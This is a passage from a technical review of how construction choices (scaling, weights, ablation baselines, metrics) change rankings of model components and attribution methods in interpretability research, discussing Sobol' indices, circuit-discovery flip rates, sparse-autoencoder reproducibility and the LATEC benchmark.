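Sobol' indices therefore depend on the list of options as much as on the score. In attribution research, scaling is likely to matter more if the list includes ranks and some signals have extreme values, such as the activation of 1,000 in the earlier example.

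### Which output to analyse

By default, COINr analyses the average shift in rank. This suits a country index, where every government cares about its position. But in a list of several hundred attention heads, most of the shift may come from heads that nobody plans to study.

The table below shows different outputs for the same four constructions of the five-component score. The average shift and the overlaps compare each ranking with the one that uses all signals and equal weights.

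| Output | Including activation | Weighting | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's score minus A's | 70% | 30% | under 1% |
| Whether B ranks above A | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Average shift in rank | 82% | 9% | 9% |
| Jaccard overlap of the top three | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Jaccard overlap of the top two | No variation | No variation | No variation |

A team that will study two components can ignore both choices, because A and B are the top two in all four constructions. A team that will study three needs to decide only about activation, which determines whether C or D ranks third. The order of A and B depends on both choices. B ranks first in only one construction, and changing either choice in that construction puts A first. The interaction between the choices therefore accounts for a third of the variance in the order, even though the choices barely interact in their effect on the scores.

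For a shortlist, the natural output is again the overlap of the top k components. If a paper claims that one head matters more than another, the researcher should analyse the order of those two heads and the gap between their scores. The average shift in rank makes sense only when readers will use the whole list.

Circuit research has the same problem. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) attributes most of the variation in circuit size to the ablation method and its replacement inputs, but finds that the evaluation metric has the largest effect on the final claim about the circuit.

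The Jaccard overlap reduces a set of components to one number, so it doesn't show which components enter or leave. *Sensitivity analysis for sets* (2023) compares several indices that apply directly to sets, using maps of where a pollutant exceeds a limit. The indices sometimes rank the inputs differently, so the overlap is a reasonable place to start. A researcher who needs more detail can check whether each borderline component makes the shortlist.

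A high index also isn't evidence that the ranking is unstable, because the indices are shares of the variation in the output. If the overlap varies only between 0.98 and 1, a choice could explain all of that variation and still be unimportant. Researchers should report the range or variance of the output next to the indices.

### Choices without numbers

Most construction choices are categorical, such as whether to use min-max scaling or ranks. Sobol' indices can handle them because the formulas average the output over the options and never do arithmetic on the options themselves. But the researcher must decide how often to sample each option. If a list contains three versions of min-max scaling and one of ranks, sampling all four equally puts min-max scaling in three quarters of the constructions.

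Some researchers fit a model that predicts the output from the choices, then measure each choice's importance in that model. *Design Choices That Matter* (2026) does this for classifiers of satellite and aerial images, using a random forest to divide performance among design choices and their interactions. In *Pinpointing Pivot Points*, Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues (2026) warn that such models often fit the real results poorly, which can make their importance values misleading.

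Their alternative, DECIDE, compares actual results. For each combination of the other choices, it measures the variance in the output across the options for one choice. The total-effect index is the average of these variances divided by the overall variance. In the calculation for A and B, changing the weights gives a variance of 0.0046 with activation and 0.0032 without it. The average is 0.0039, which is 30% of the overall variance.

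DECIDE can also report the largest range instead of the average variance. This is useful when a choice has little effect on the ranking in most constructions but changes it drastically in a few. Replacing zeros before taking a geometric mean could have this effect, because the replacement value matters only for components with a zero on some signal.

Removing impossible combinations, such as z-scores with a geometric mean, makes the choices dependent on each other, so the variance no longer divides neatly into separate effects and interactions. A simple solution is to merge scaling and averaging into one choice whose options are the valid pairs. The researcher can then interpret the index for the merged choice, but no longer has separate indices for scaling and averaging.

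### Nested choices

A nested choice exists only under certain options for another choice. For example, the replacement value for zeros matters under the geometric mean but not under the arithmetic mean. In Mahale's study, the replacement inputs are nested within the ablation methods that use them.

*Conditional PED-ANOVA* (Baba, Ozaki and Watanabe, 2026) studies this problem for hyperparameters, the settings researchers choose before training a model. It shows that standard importance measures can credit a nested choice with the effect of the choice it depends on.

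Suppose the average shift in rank is 0 under the arithmetic mean and 4 under the geometric mean, with either of two replacement values. If the data record the replacement value as "none" for the arithmetic mean, the shift can be predicted exactly from the replacement value. The replacement value therefore has a first-order index of 1, even though switching between the two values never changes the shift.

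Baba and colleagues avoid this by measuring the importance of a nested choice only within cases where the same options are available. In the example, the variance between the two replacement values under the geometric mean is 0, so the nested choice has zero importance and the whole effect is attributed to the type of average.

The OECD Handbook's analyses also contain a nested choice, since the choice of expert matters only under some weighting schemes. One scheme gives each country the weights that suit it best and needs no expert, but the simulation still draws an expert in every run to keep the design regular. This works for estimating total effects because the draw has no effect under that scheme. To measure how much the expert matters when experts are used, a researcher would need to analyse the other schemes separately.

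### What a full check costs

Let k be the number of choices and N the number of starting constructions in the sample. The method that Lo Piano and colleagues describe takes N(k + 1) runs to estimate the total effects alone. It runs each starting construction once, then once more for each choice, changing only that choice. COINr estimates both indices with N(k + 2) runs.

Another method in *Monte Carlo estimators of first-and total-orders Sobol' indices* (2020) needs 2N(k + 1) runs. The 11,264 runs for the Technology Achievement Index match this formula with N = 512 and k = 10.

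With five choices and N = 500, COINr's design requires 3,500 runs. The older COINr guide reports an average of 0.37 seconds per run for its index, and at that speed the full analysis would take about 22 minutes. A researcher could use COINr for an attribution score by entering components as countries and signals as indicators. Its `get_sensitivity()` function handles discrete options and estimates confidence intervals. Analysing the top-k overlap requires extra code because the function's built-in output is the average shift in rank.

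The intervals matter because the estimates can be imprecise. With N = 500, the older guide's 90% interval for the first-order index of scaling runs from 0.30 to 0.77, compared with 0.72 to 0.88 for its total effect. For the weights, the guide estimates a first-order index of 0.23 and a total effect of 0.17. The true first-order index cannot exceed the total effect when the choices are independent, so the higher first-order estimate must be due to sampling error.

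Computing every combination avoids this error when there are few enough to compute. Four sets of signals, three scaling methods, three sets of weights and two kinds of average give only 72 ways to construct the score.

These costs assume that the signals already exist. Generating new signals is usually far more expensive:

| Choice | New model runs? |
|---|---|
| Replacement value for ablation | Yes |
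| New prompts or contrasting inputs | Yes |
| Resampling of existing prompts | No, if the signals are stored for each prompt |
| Signals to include | No, if they are all stored |
| Scaling, weights and combining rule | No |

Suppose a model has 1,024 attention heads and the researcher ablates each one on 100 prompts. This takes 102,400 forward passes for one replacement value and 307,200 for three. The researcher can store the three sets of results and reuse them in all 3,500 constructions. Repeating the ablations for every construction would take about 358 million passes and give the same answer. Mahale likewise reused 1,320 circuit searches across 15,840 combinations of settings, and the analysis did not need a graphics processor.

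When the items are connections, even one set of exact measurements can take too much compute. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) uses exact activation patching only on GPT-2 small and a single task, because the method needs a forward pass for every connection. Mahale counts 32,491 connections in that model.

A researcher with limited compute can start with the choices that need no new model runs. For the choices that do, the researcher can save compute by testing two very different options instead of many similar ones, and by starting with components near the shortlist's cut-off. The resulting indices apply only to those components, but they can show whether a different replacement value is likely to change the shortlist before the researcher runs a full set of ablations.

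## Which rankings of model components survive

Most of the evidence on which rankings survive concerns single attribution signals. Researchers have varied the prompts, the replacement values for ablation, the gradient formula and the rule that turns scores into a circuit, but not the scaling, weights or rule used to combine signals into a composite score. Their results therefore apply to composites only by inference. Averaging can reduce the instability of one signal, but not instability that all the signals share.

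Most of these studies also compare circuits, not full rankings. A circuit usually consists of the connections ranked above some cutoff, so the overlap between two circuits shows how stable the set of top-ranked connections is.

### 15,840 ways to find one circuit

In August 2026, Mahale ran the broadest test, which checked whether two competent analysts who study the same model with the same software would reach the same conclusion. This matters in practice because the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work, and a circuit could be part of that documentation.

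The model is GPT-2 small and the task is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Mahale took every option for seven choices from a published implementation:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Discovery objective, which determines how connections are scored | 7, of which 6 ran |
| Ablation method | 7 |
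| Contrasting inputs | 4, for the five ablation methods that use them |
| Evaluation metric | 4 |
| Threshold for accepting a circuit | 3 |
| Wording of the prompts | 2 |
| Random sample of prompts | 5 |

The ablation methods and contrasting inputs give 5 · 4 + 2 = 22 valid pairs. With six objectives, two wordings and five samples, that makes 1,320 searches. Each search has 12 combinations of metric and threshold, for a total of 15,840 constructions. The seventh objective crashed every time because of a software library error, and Mahale left that objective out instead of fixing the error.

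The study is preregistered, meaning that Mahale fixed the analysis plan before the main run. A fixed program turns each circuit into a short claim about where the behaviour happens (early, middle or late layers) and how large the circuit is (sparse, moderate or distributed). The main result is the flip rate, which is the chance that two constructions give different claims:

flip rate = 1 − (sum of n · (n − 1) over all claims) / (N · (N − 1)),

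where n is the number of constructions that give a particular claim and N is the total. If three of five constructions give one claim and two give another, the flip rate is 1 − (6 + 2)/20 = 60%.

Only 7,561 constructions produced a claim. Among these, the flip rate was 73.2%, and the median pair of circuits had a Jaccard overlap of 4%. The two most common claims contradict each other about where the model does the task. The claim of a distributed circuit in early layers came from 41.1% of the constructions, and the claim of a sparse circuit in late layers came from 28.5%.

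Mahale proposes filing a claim only if it holds in a stated share of constructions. The loosest standard in the plan was 80%. The proposal applies the idea of rank acceptability to a conclusion instead of a rank.

### What standardising a choice achieves

The next table gives the flip rate when both constructions in a pair use the same option for one choice.

| Choice held fixed | Flip rate |
|---|---|
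| None | 73.2% |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Ablation method | 70.1% |
| Discovery objective | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Contrasting inputs | 70.9% |
| Wording of the prompts | 72.3% |
| Sample of prompts | 73.1% |

The evaluation metric matters most for the claim, but it accounts for only 0.7% of the variance in circuit size (on a logarithmic scale), while the interaction between the ablation method and the contrasting inputs accounts for 78.8%. These results can differ because size is a number and the claim is a category. Circuits with 5,000 and 10,000 connections all give the same claim, whereas 45% of pairs of circuits with exactly 10 connections give different claims. As with Sobol' indices, which factor matters most depends on which output the researcher analyses. A regulator who standardised the ablation method because it drives circuit size would lower the flip rate by only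 three percentage points.

Part of the disagreement is only about circuit size. The flip rate is 57.3% when the claim specifies the layers but not the size, and it falls to 27.1% when the two circuits must also have the same number of connections.

The 27.1% flip rate for same-size pairs averages over very different cases. At 5,000 and 10,000 connections, every circuit gives the same claim, and these two sizes account for about 40% of the pairs. For circuits of 2,000 connections or fewer, which a person might hope to study, the flip rate is about 45%.

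Mahale also drew random circuits of the same sizes as the real ones. When both circuits in each pair have the same size, the flip rate is 27.5% for real circuits and 42.3% for random ones. At 20 connections, it is 34% for real circuits and 66% for random ones. The attribution scores therefore contain information about which layers matter, but too little to make the claim reliable. Over all sizes together, the random circuits had a flip rate of 67.7%, which misleadingly made them look more stable than the real ones, because a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches all 156 attention heads and feed-forward blocks in the model and so always gives the same claim.

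### How the discard rule shaped the result

A construction produced a claim only if some circuit passed its threshold, and 52.3% of constructions had no such circuit. The losses were very uneven:

| Evaluation metric | Constructions kept | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness (the effect of removing the circuit) | 3,947 | 0.3% |
| KL divergence (the difference between the output distributions) | 1,467 | 63.0% |
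| Logit difference | 1,270 | 67.9% |
| Sufficiency (the performance of the circuit alone) | 877 | 77.9% |

Comprehensiveness was the metric in a quarter of the original constructions but in 52% of those that survived. Its share is even larger among pairs that use the same metric, at about 77%, so the 59.4% flip rate for a fixed metric mostly describes analysts who both use comprehensiveness.

The flip rate also leaves out pairs where one analyst finds a circuit and the other finds none. A regulator might reasonably count those as disagreements too.

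Mahale acknowledges these problems and notes that the study covers only one model and one task. A replication on Pythia-160M, another small language model, is preregistered but has not yet been run.

### New prompts and new formulas

Mahale's results show little effect from the sample of prompts because the other choices vary so much more. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested the effect of the data separately. They measured the exact patching effect of each connection in GPT-2 small on individual prompts, and the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With edge attribution patching (EAP), which applies attribution patching to connections, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. EAP's gradient approximation therefore adds noise to an effect that already varies from prompt to prompt.

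They then repeatedly searched for circuits with EAP-IG, a version of EAP that averages gradients along a path between the two inputs. The table gives the mean Jaccard overlap between the resulting circuits. In the greater-than task, the model has to name a year later than the one in the prompt, and in subject–verb agreement it has to choose the right verb form.

| Task and model | Resampled prompts | New dataset | Paraphrased prompts |
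|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Greater-than, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Subject–verb agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | Not tested |
| Average over all models and tasks tested | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

Resampling gives the lowest overlap, which is odd because entirely new datasets of the same size should vary at least as much. The circuits from resampled prompts also matched the full model's answers much less often. On IOI with Llama-3.2-1B, they differed from it on 66% of inputs, compared with 15% for circuits from new datasets. The two tests probably differ in more than how they draw the prompts, so comparing the columns does not cleanly separate the causes of variation.

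Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the mean overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. Of the eight model–task combinations they resampled, only subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small meets this standard.

In some cases, changing the formula on fixed data had a larger effect. For the greater-than task in an instruction-tuned version of Llama, seven ways of scoring and combining the effects were compared with a typical (median) circuit. Combining scores across prompts with the median instead of the sum, with everything else the same, lowered the overlap with that circuit from 0.57 to 0.09. Part of this drop is due to size. The median rule kept only 10 connections and the typical circuit had 28, so the overlap could not have exceeded 0.36. Six of the seven circuits had almost the same error (19% or 20%), so a researcher could not choose among them by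 faithfulness alone.

The strength of the intervention also matters. When Méloux and colleagues made contrasting inputs by adding random noise to the word embeddings, the selected connections changed with the amount of noise.

### Two attribution methods on the same tasks

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (May 2026), Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the gradient with a layer-wise relevance propagation signal. They used five language models and six tasks, with 1,000 examples per task. They kept the top 10% of components for each example, then defined a task's circuit as the components kept for at least half of the examples.

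The two methods' scores for the same example had a mean Spearman correlation of 0.36. The resulting circuits had a Jaccard overlap of 0.23 for attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and 0.16 for individual neurons. This low overlap is unsurprising, because the correlation also reflects agreement on components outside the circuits.

EAP-IG circuits for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, so changing the attribution method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. This matters for composites such as Higgins and colleagues' protein score, which averages integrated gradients with relevance propagation. If the top-ranked components differ this much between the two signals in a language model, the signals' weights could determine much of the shortlist.

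### Three kinds of variance and a partial fix

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, June 2026) separates three causes of instability and offers a remedy for only one, the variation between samples of prompts.

CEAP corrects a flaw in EAP-IG. EAP-IG moves the input from x′ to x in equal steps, averages the gradients and multiplies the average by the total change in activation. But the activation may change a lot in one step and very little in the next. CEAP instead multiplies each gradient by the change in activation during that step.

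The toy component from the first section, whose output levels off at an activation of 1, shows the difference. Suppose that over four equal steps of the input, the activation rises from 0 to 1, then to 1.3, 1.6 and 2. The gradients at the start of each step are 1, 0, 0 and 0.

- EAP-IG gives 2 · (1 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5.
- CEAP gives 1 · 1 + 0.3 · 0 + 0.3 · 0 + 0.4 · 0 = 1, which is the true effect.

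Integrated gradients gave the right answer in the earlier calculation because the path ran evenly through the activations, whereas here it runs evenly through the inputs.

Wu and colleagues prove that when an output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP's score ranks the branches in the same order as activation patching, while EAP-IG's may not. In tests on four models and three tasks, the circuits CEAP found from different samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped with each other at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and often more. The two methods' circuits were similarly faithful, so CEAP did not gain stability by choosing irrelevant connections.

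Circuits found with CEAP still vary with the wording of the task. When Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each prompt, the circuits clustered by sentence template. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates formed two groups whose circuits barely overlapped. This seems to conflict with the high overlap for paraphrased prompts in the table above. A likely reason is that averaging over several templates gives a blended circuit, which can stay similar when prompts are paraphrased even if each template uses its own connections. In models with sparser weights, circuits overlapped more between templates but also between unrelated tasks, so sparsity did not clearly solve the problem.

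Wu and colleagues consider the last kind of variance, in faithfulness on individual prompts, largely harmless. Faithfulness is the circuit's effect divided by the full model's effect, so it becomes extreme when the model's effect is close to zero. A circuit effect of 0.6 against a model effect of 0.1 gives a faithfulness of 6, while 4.5 against 5 gives 0.9, even though the two effects differ by 0.5 in both cases.

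### Massive activations in sparse-autoencoder rankings

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, November 2026) comes closest to testing the parts of a composite score together, because it compares several importance measures on the same features. Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders several times on the same model and data, changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as shared if another run contained a feature pointing in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features.

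The cause is a few extremely large activations that language models produce at certain positions. In most of the models tested, these values put more than 90% of the variance in activations along a single direction. An autoencoder can represent that direction with one feature or with several features that partly cancel each other.

For example, suppose the activation to rebuild is 12 units along the main direction and 0 along a second one. Two features with contributions of (6, 8) and (6, −8) add up to (12, 0). Removing either one leaves an error of 8 units in the second direction. Both features look very important as a result, but another training run may build the same 12 units from entirely different pairs of features. Delisle and Tan tested this explanation by removing only the part of each top feature that lies outside the main direction. In four models, this reproduced 88% to 100% of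 the damage from removing the whole feature.

The table gives the share of features with a match in another run. The last column shows the zero-ablation result when Delisle and Tan removed the main direction before training the autoencoder and added it back afterwards.

| Model | All features | Top 50: zero ablation | Top 50: mean ablation | Top 50: gradient times activation | Top 50: integrated gradients | Top 50: zero ablation, after the fix |
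|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 47% | 6% | 4% | 13% | 7% | 73% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 63% | 6% | 2% | 6% | 10% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 40% | 40% | 17% | 11% | 95% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 58% | 87% | 87% | 46% | 34% | 94% |

In the first three models, all four measures select features that are less reproducible than average. A composite of these measures would very probably do the same, whatever the weights, because the problem is in the list of features. In Gemma-2-2B, the ablation rankings are reproducible but the gradient rankings are not, so the choice of signal matters in that model.

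Delisle and Tan also used a different kind of ablation, which replaced a feature's activation only where the feature was active, with another nonzero value drawn from the same feature. Under this ablation, the top 50 in GPT-2 had an 83% match rate even without the fix, but the rate in Pythia-1.4B was still only 28%.

A researcher with an existing autoencoder can avoid retraining by excluding features that align with the dominant direction. This excluded 0.7% to 3.9% of features and raised the match rate for the top 50 to between 78% and 96%. For a composite, the exclusion should come before scaling, because these features can also set a signal's highest value.

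### Different circuits, same computation

Low overlap between circuits matters less if the circuits are interchangeable. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The models had to copy the word that followed the same sequence earlier in the prompt. The researchers found the circuits with ACDC, which removes connections one at a time if doing so barely changes the output. They kept the task the same but drew the words from four frequency bands, from rarer to more common, plus a mixed control.

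The circuits for different bands looked different, with a Jaccard overlap of only 0.37 in the largest model. Several tests suggest that they do the same job:

- **Transfer.** Connections found in only one condition improved accuracy on the other conditions by 81% to 97% as much as on their own.
- **Shared core.** In the four larger models, connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions achieved nearly the same accuracy as the full circuit.
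- **Repeated searches.** In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three searches within a band. Yet across all five models, circuits did about as well on another search's test data as on their own.
- **Swapped activations.** In the four larger models, inserting the internal state from a prompt in one band into a run on another band changed the answer as expected at least 94% of the time.

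They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small models to copy from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorised answer after another, and confirmed by ablation that the two rules used different components. In these models, connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the different circuits to redundancy. If either of two connections is enough, a method that removes connections in sequence keeps whichever one it tests last. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), ACDC found substantially different circuits when only the order of the heads within each layer changed, which supports this explanation.

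Mahale anticipated this objection and checked whether the IOI circuits were right and wrong on the same examples. Two circuits agreed on 60.3% of examples, but circuits with the same accuracies would agree on about 59.7% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was therefore

(0.603 − 0.597) / (1 − 0.597) = 0.015,

where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size.

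Bayat Makou and colleagues report much higher agreement, 78% to 93% in the four larger models, but they don't apply the correction for chance. Their circuits had average accuracies of 88% to 96%, and circuits that accurate would agree on about 79% to 92% of examples even if their errors were independent. The raw agreement is therefore weak evidence for a common mechanism, and their transfer and activation-swapping tests provide much stronger evidence.

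The kappa result shows that the circuits are not interchangeable in practice, but it doesn't show that the model has several mechanisms for IOI. Two incomplete copies of one mechanism can fail on different examples because each lacks different connections. Mahale's pool also includes circuits that were right only 51% of the time, and a circuit that barely does the task reveals little about how the model does it.

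The studies also differed in what they varied. Mahale varied the search method, whereas Bayat Makou and colleagues used one method and circuits that mostly kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. When Bayat Makou and colleagues switched to EAP-IG at the same circuit size, the overlap with ACDC was 0.28 to 0.60, and accuracy in the largest model fell from 88% to 2%. Their argument is therefore convincing for repeated searches with one good method, but not for disagreement between methods.

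### What persisted

The most stable results concern whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and which of them make the shortlist more than their order within it.

| What recurred | What changed | What did not recur |
|---|---|---|
| The top six of 16 heads in a particle-physics classifier | Five training runs | Their order |
| 19 of the top 20 heads for IOI in GPT-2 | Attribution patching instead of activation patching | One head fell from 7th to 27th |
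| About 89% of each example's heads and feed-forward blocks (EAP-IG) | Different examples of one task | About 96% of each example's neurons |
| 57% to 82% of connections shared by all frequency conditions | Three searches | 98% to 99% of connections found in one condition |
| Four connections in more than 80% of 330 circuits | Prompts, patching, scoring and combining rules together | Most of the other 460 connections ever selected |

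The first row is from *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, which studies a very small model. Language models may be less stable when retrained. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) reports that the heads that vary between training runs tend to matter more in later layers, although the correlations are small and noisy.

The second row, from *When Attribution Patching Lies*, also shows why a shortlist can be more reliable than a full ranking. Across several models and tasks, the Kendall correlation between the two methods' rankings of heads was only 0.35 to 0.72. If there were no ties, the methods put 68% to 86% of pairs of heads in the same order.

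*Beyond Patching* (2026) also reports that the ten heads in GPT-2 small ranked highest by EAP-IG and the ten ranked highest by a new spectral method were all among the 26 that earlier research had identified as part of the IOI circuit. The two top tens could still have no heads in common, since 26 heads are enough to fill both lists without overlap. An individual head's rank can also change a lot between methods, as it did for head 6 in layer 9 in Arora and colleagues' comparison.

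The four persistent connections in the last row come from Méloux and colleagues' greater-than experiment in GPT-2 small. Three link feed-forward blocks to each other or to the output, and the fourth links head 9 in layer 9 to the output. The paper's text puts the number of connections above 80% at seven, but its list of frequencies has only four.

Heads and feed-forward blocks can persist in rankings simply because some of them matter for almost every task. Li and Subramani found that removing a task's own EAP-IG circuit of heads and feed-forward blocks lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were feed-forward blocks. By contrast, few neurons recurred between examples, but removing a task's own neurons did 27 to 29 points more damage than removing another task's.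 In Gemma-2-2B, sparse-autoencoder features behaved much like neurons.

A ranking of heads and blocks by a composite of these signals is therefore more likely to survive new prompts, but the top places may go to components that every task needs. Ranking the components on a second task as well would reveal this, because those specific to the first task should rank lower on the second.

Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search for connections and keeping only those that appear in most runs, which raised accuracy by about five percentage points. The same majority rule could apply to components shortlisted by a composite score, with each run using a new sample of prompts and a different reasonable way of constructing the score.

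## Which rankings of attribution methods survive

A leaderboard of attribution methods is built like a composite attribution score. The items are the methods, such as integrated gradients or LIME, and the signals are the metrics used to evaluate them. Someone has to choose the metrics, put them on a common scale and average them over models and datasets. Most of the evidence on whether these rankings survive comes from attributions to input features, such as pixels or words.

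### Seventeen methods and twenty metrics

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) introduces LATEC, a benchmark of 17 methods on images, 3D volumes (such as medical scans) and point clouds (objects represented as sets of points in space). Each type of data has three datasets and three model architectures. Some methods work only with some models, which leaves 7,560 combinations of method, metric, dataset and model.

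The 20 metrics fall under three criteria. Eleven measure faithfulness and six measure robustness, which here means that an explanation stays similar when the input changes slightly. The other three measure complexity, or how far an explanation spreads over many features. The ranking takes four steps:

1. Score 50 inputs for each combination, standardise the scores and take the median.
2. Average the medians over datasets and models.
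3. Rank the methods on each metric.
4. Average each method's ranks over the metrics of one criterion.

The last step is equivalent to Borda's rule and just as sensitive to which items are included. Klein and colleagues also publish the rank on every metric, so readers can see differences between metrics that the average hides. The table gives the image ranks of two methods, where 1 is best and 17 is worst. LRP attention, which works only on transformers, uses relevance propagation to filter a model's attention.

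| Faithfulness metric | What it checks | LIME | LRP attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | Do summed attributions track output changes when sets of pixels are replaced? | 14 | 16 |
| Faithfulness estimate | Do attributions track the fall in the predicted class's probability? | 17 | 5 |
| Monotonicity correlation | Do attribution sizes track the uncertainty of the prediction? | 17 | 10 |
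| Pixel flipping | Does the prediction change when pixels are replaced in order of attribution? | 17 | 1 |
| Region perturbation | The same, with whole regions | 16 | 1 |
| Insertion | Does the prediction recover as top pixels return to a blurred image? | 17 | 4 |
| Deletion | Does the prediction collapse as top pixels disappear? | 17 | 6 |
| Iterative removal of features | The same, with image segments | 12 | 16 |
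| Remove and debias | Does accuracy fall when noisy estimates replace the top pixels? | 10 | 1 |
| Sufficiency | Do inputs with similar explanations get the same label? | 9 | 17 |
| Infidelity | Do attributions predict the output change under random perturbations? | 16 | 6 |

LIME never ranks above ninth, so its low position on images hardly depends on the choice of metric. LRP attention comes first on three metrics and 16th or 17th on three others. Its average rank is 7.5, but no metric puts it seventh or eighth. The standard deviation of its ranks is 6.0, compared with 2.9 for LIME. If every metric ranked methods at random, the expected standard deviation would be about 4.9.

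Klein and colleagues tested for each method whether the metrics agreed significantly better than random rankings would. On images, the metrics agreed this well in a large majority of cases for Kernel SHAP, expected gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP, but in only about 27% of cases for four other methods, including occlusion and gradient times input.

The metrics disagree partly because a metric can favour methods that work the way it does. Occlusion covers part of an image and records the change in the output. It ranks third under region perturbation, which also replaces whole regions. It ranks only 12th, 15th and 16th under insertion, deletion and pixel flipping, which work with much smaller groups of pixels. Those three metrics also tend to rank methods alike, so a benchmark that includes all three counts nearly the same evidence three times.

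Rankings were similar across datasets and architectures within a data type, with exceptions such as relevance propagation, but changed much more between data types. On point clouds, LIME had the best average faithfulness rank of the 14 methods tested, at 5.2.

Klein and colleagues recommend expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many reference inputs, as consistently among the best methods for faithfulness and robustness. Their results support this for images and volumes but not for point clouds, where its average ranks of 8.0 for faithfulness and 7.5 for robustness are at or just below the middle of 14 places.

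### One ranking from three criteria

LATEC ranks attribution methods separately on faithfulness, robustness and complexity. Combining these rankings into one leaderboard requires weights, and two common weightings produce different winners. The table below applies both to LATEC's rankings of 14 methods for convolutional networks on images (half places are ties). A plain average over all 20 metrics gives faithfulness a weight of 11/20, robustness 6/20 and complexity 3/20.

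| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Complexity | Criteria weighted equally | Metrics weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gradients | 1 | 2 | 13.5 | 5.5 | 3.2 |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 2 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| GradCAM | 3 | 2 | 12 | 5.7 | 4.1 |
| DeepLIFT | 7 | 8 | 1 | 5.3 | 6.4 |

Expected gradients ranks first if every metric counts equally, but third, behind DeepLIFT SHAP and DeepLIFT, if every criterion counts equally. The ranking changes because counting metrics equally implicitly gives more weight to the criteria for which researchers happen to have invented more metrics.

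The three complexity metrics agree with each other almost perfectly, yet Klein and colleagues trust them least. They agree because they all treat each pixel separately and reward methods that mark a few isolated pixels. A method that highlights one compact region scores badly, although a person may find that region easier to understand.

### What replaces the removed pixels

Even a single metric has settings that can change the ranking. Deletion replaces the most important pixels step by step and adds up the model's output after each step, so a lower total is better. Insertion starts from an image with every pixel replaced and restores the most important ones first. Both need a baseline, which is what replaces a removed pixel.

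*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) compared attribution methods under 11 baselines, including black, the average colour, random noise and shuffled pixels. On the image classifier ResNet50, the deletion ranking changed greatly with the baseline, so a researcher could pick a baseline that favours a particular method. The insertion ranking was much more stable, though less so on a vision transformer.

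The dependence on the baseline appears even in a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose two pixels have weights of 4 and 1 and values of 0.1 and 0.8.

- Setting a pixel to zero changes the output by its weight times its value, which is 0.4 for the first pixel and 0.8 for the second.
- Adding random noise with an average of 0.5 changes the output by half the weight, on average, which is 2 for the first pixel and 0.5 for the second.

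The second pixel matters more with the zero baseline, and the first matters more with the noise baseline. Picard and colleagues prove that with zeros, methods that order pixels by weight times value, such as gradient times input and integrated gradients, get the best possible deletion score. They conclude that with added noise, methods that order pixels by weight alone, such as the plain gradient, get the best possible score.

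The second proof has a sign error. Noise with a positive average raises the output when the weight is positive, so deleting the feature with the lowest weight first, not the highest, gives the lowest deletion total. The best order still depends on the weights alone, so it can differ between the two baselines even in a linear model.

Insertion gives a stable ranking because it favours methods that quickly make the image resemble the training data, whichever baseline the researcher uses. It starts from an image unlike anything in that data, and Picard and colleagues estimate that 80% of the insertion score comes from such out-of-distribution images. Most of the deletion score comes from images closer to normal, so insertion's more stable ranking is not necessarily more faithful than deletion's.

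No ordinary baseline avoided the problem, because those that removed more information also pushed the images further from the training data. Replacing pixels with realistic content from an image generator doesn't solve it either. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a generator may replace the removed snow with more snow, leaving the evidence in the image.

For each model, Picard and colleagues instead construct an image that brings the activations just before the last layer close to zero. This gave a better trade-off than the existing baselines, but it depends on an optimisation that may not find the best image. They also tested a metric that subtracts the deletion score from the insertion score. Earlier work had proposed this metric to remedy baseline dependence, but its ranking of attribution methods still changed with the baseline.

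### Three faithfulness criteria with three winners

Standardising the baseline would not make all faithfulness metrics agree, because they test different claims. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this for three common criteria:

- **Infidelity**, which Decker and colleagues also used, is the average squared error in the predicted output changes. Lower is better.
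- **Sufficiency** is the fall in the output when the model sees only the top features. Lower is better. (LATEC uses the same name for a different metric.)
- **Comprehensiveness** is the fall in the output when the top features are removed. Higher is better.

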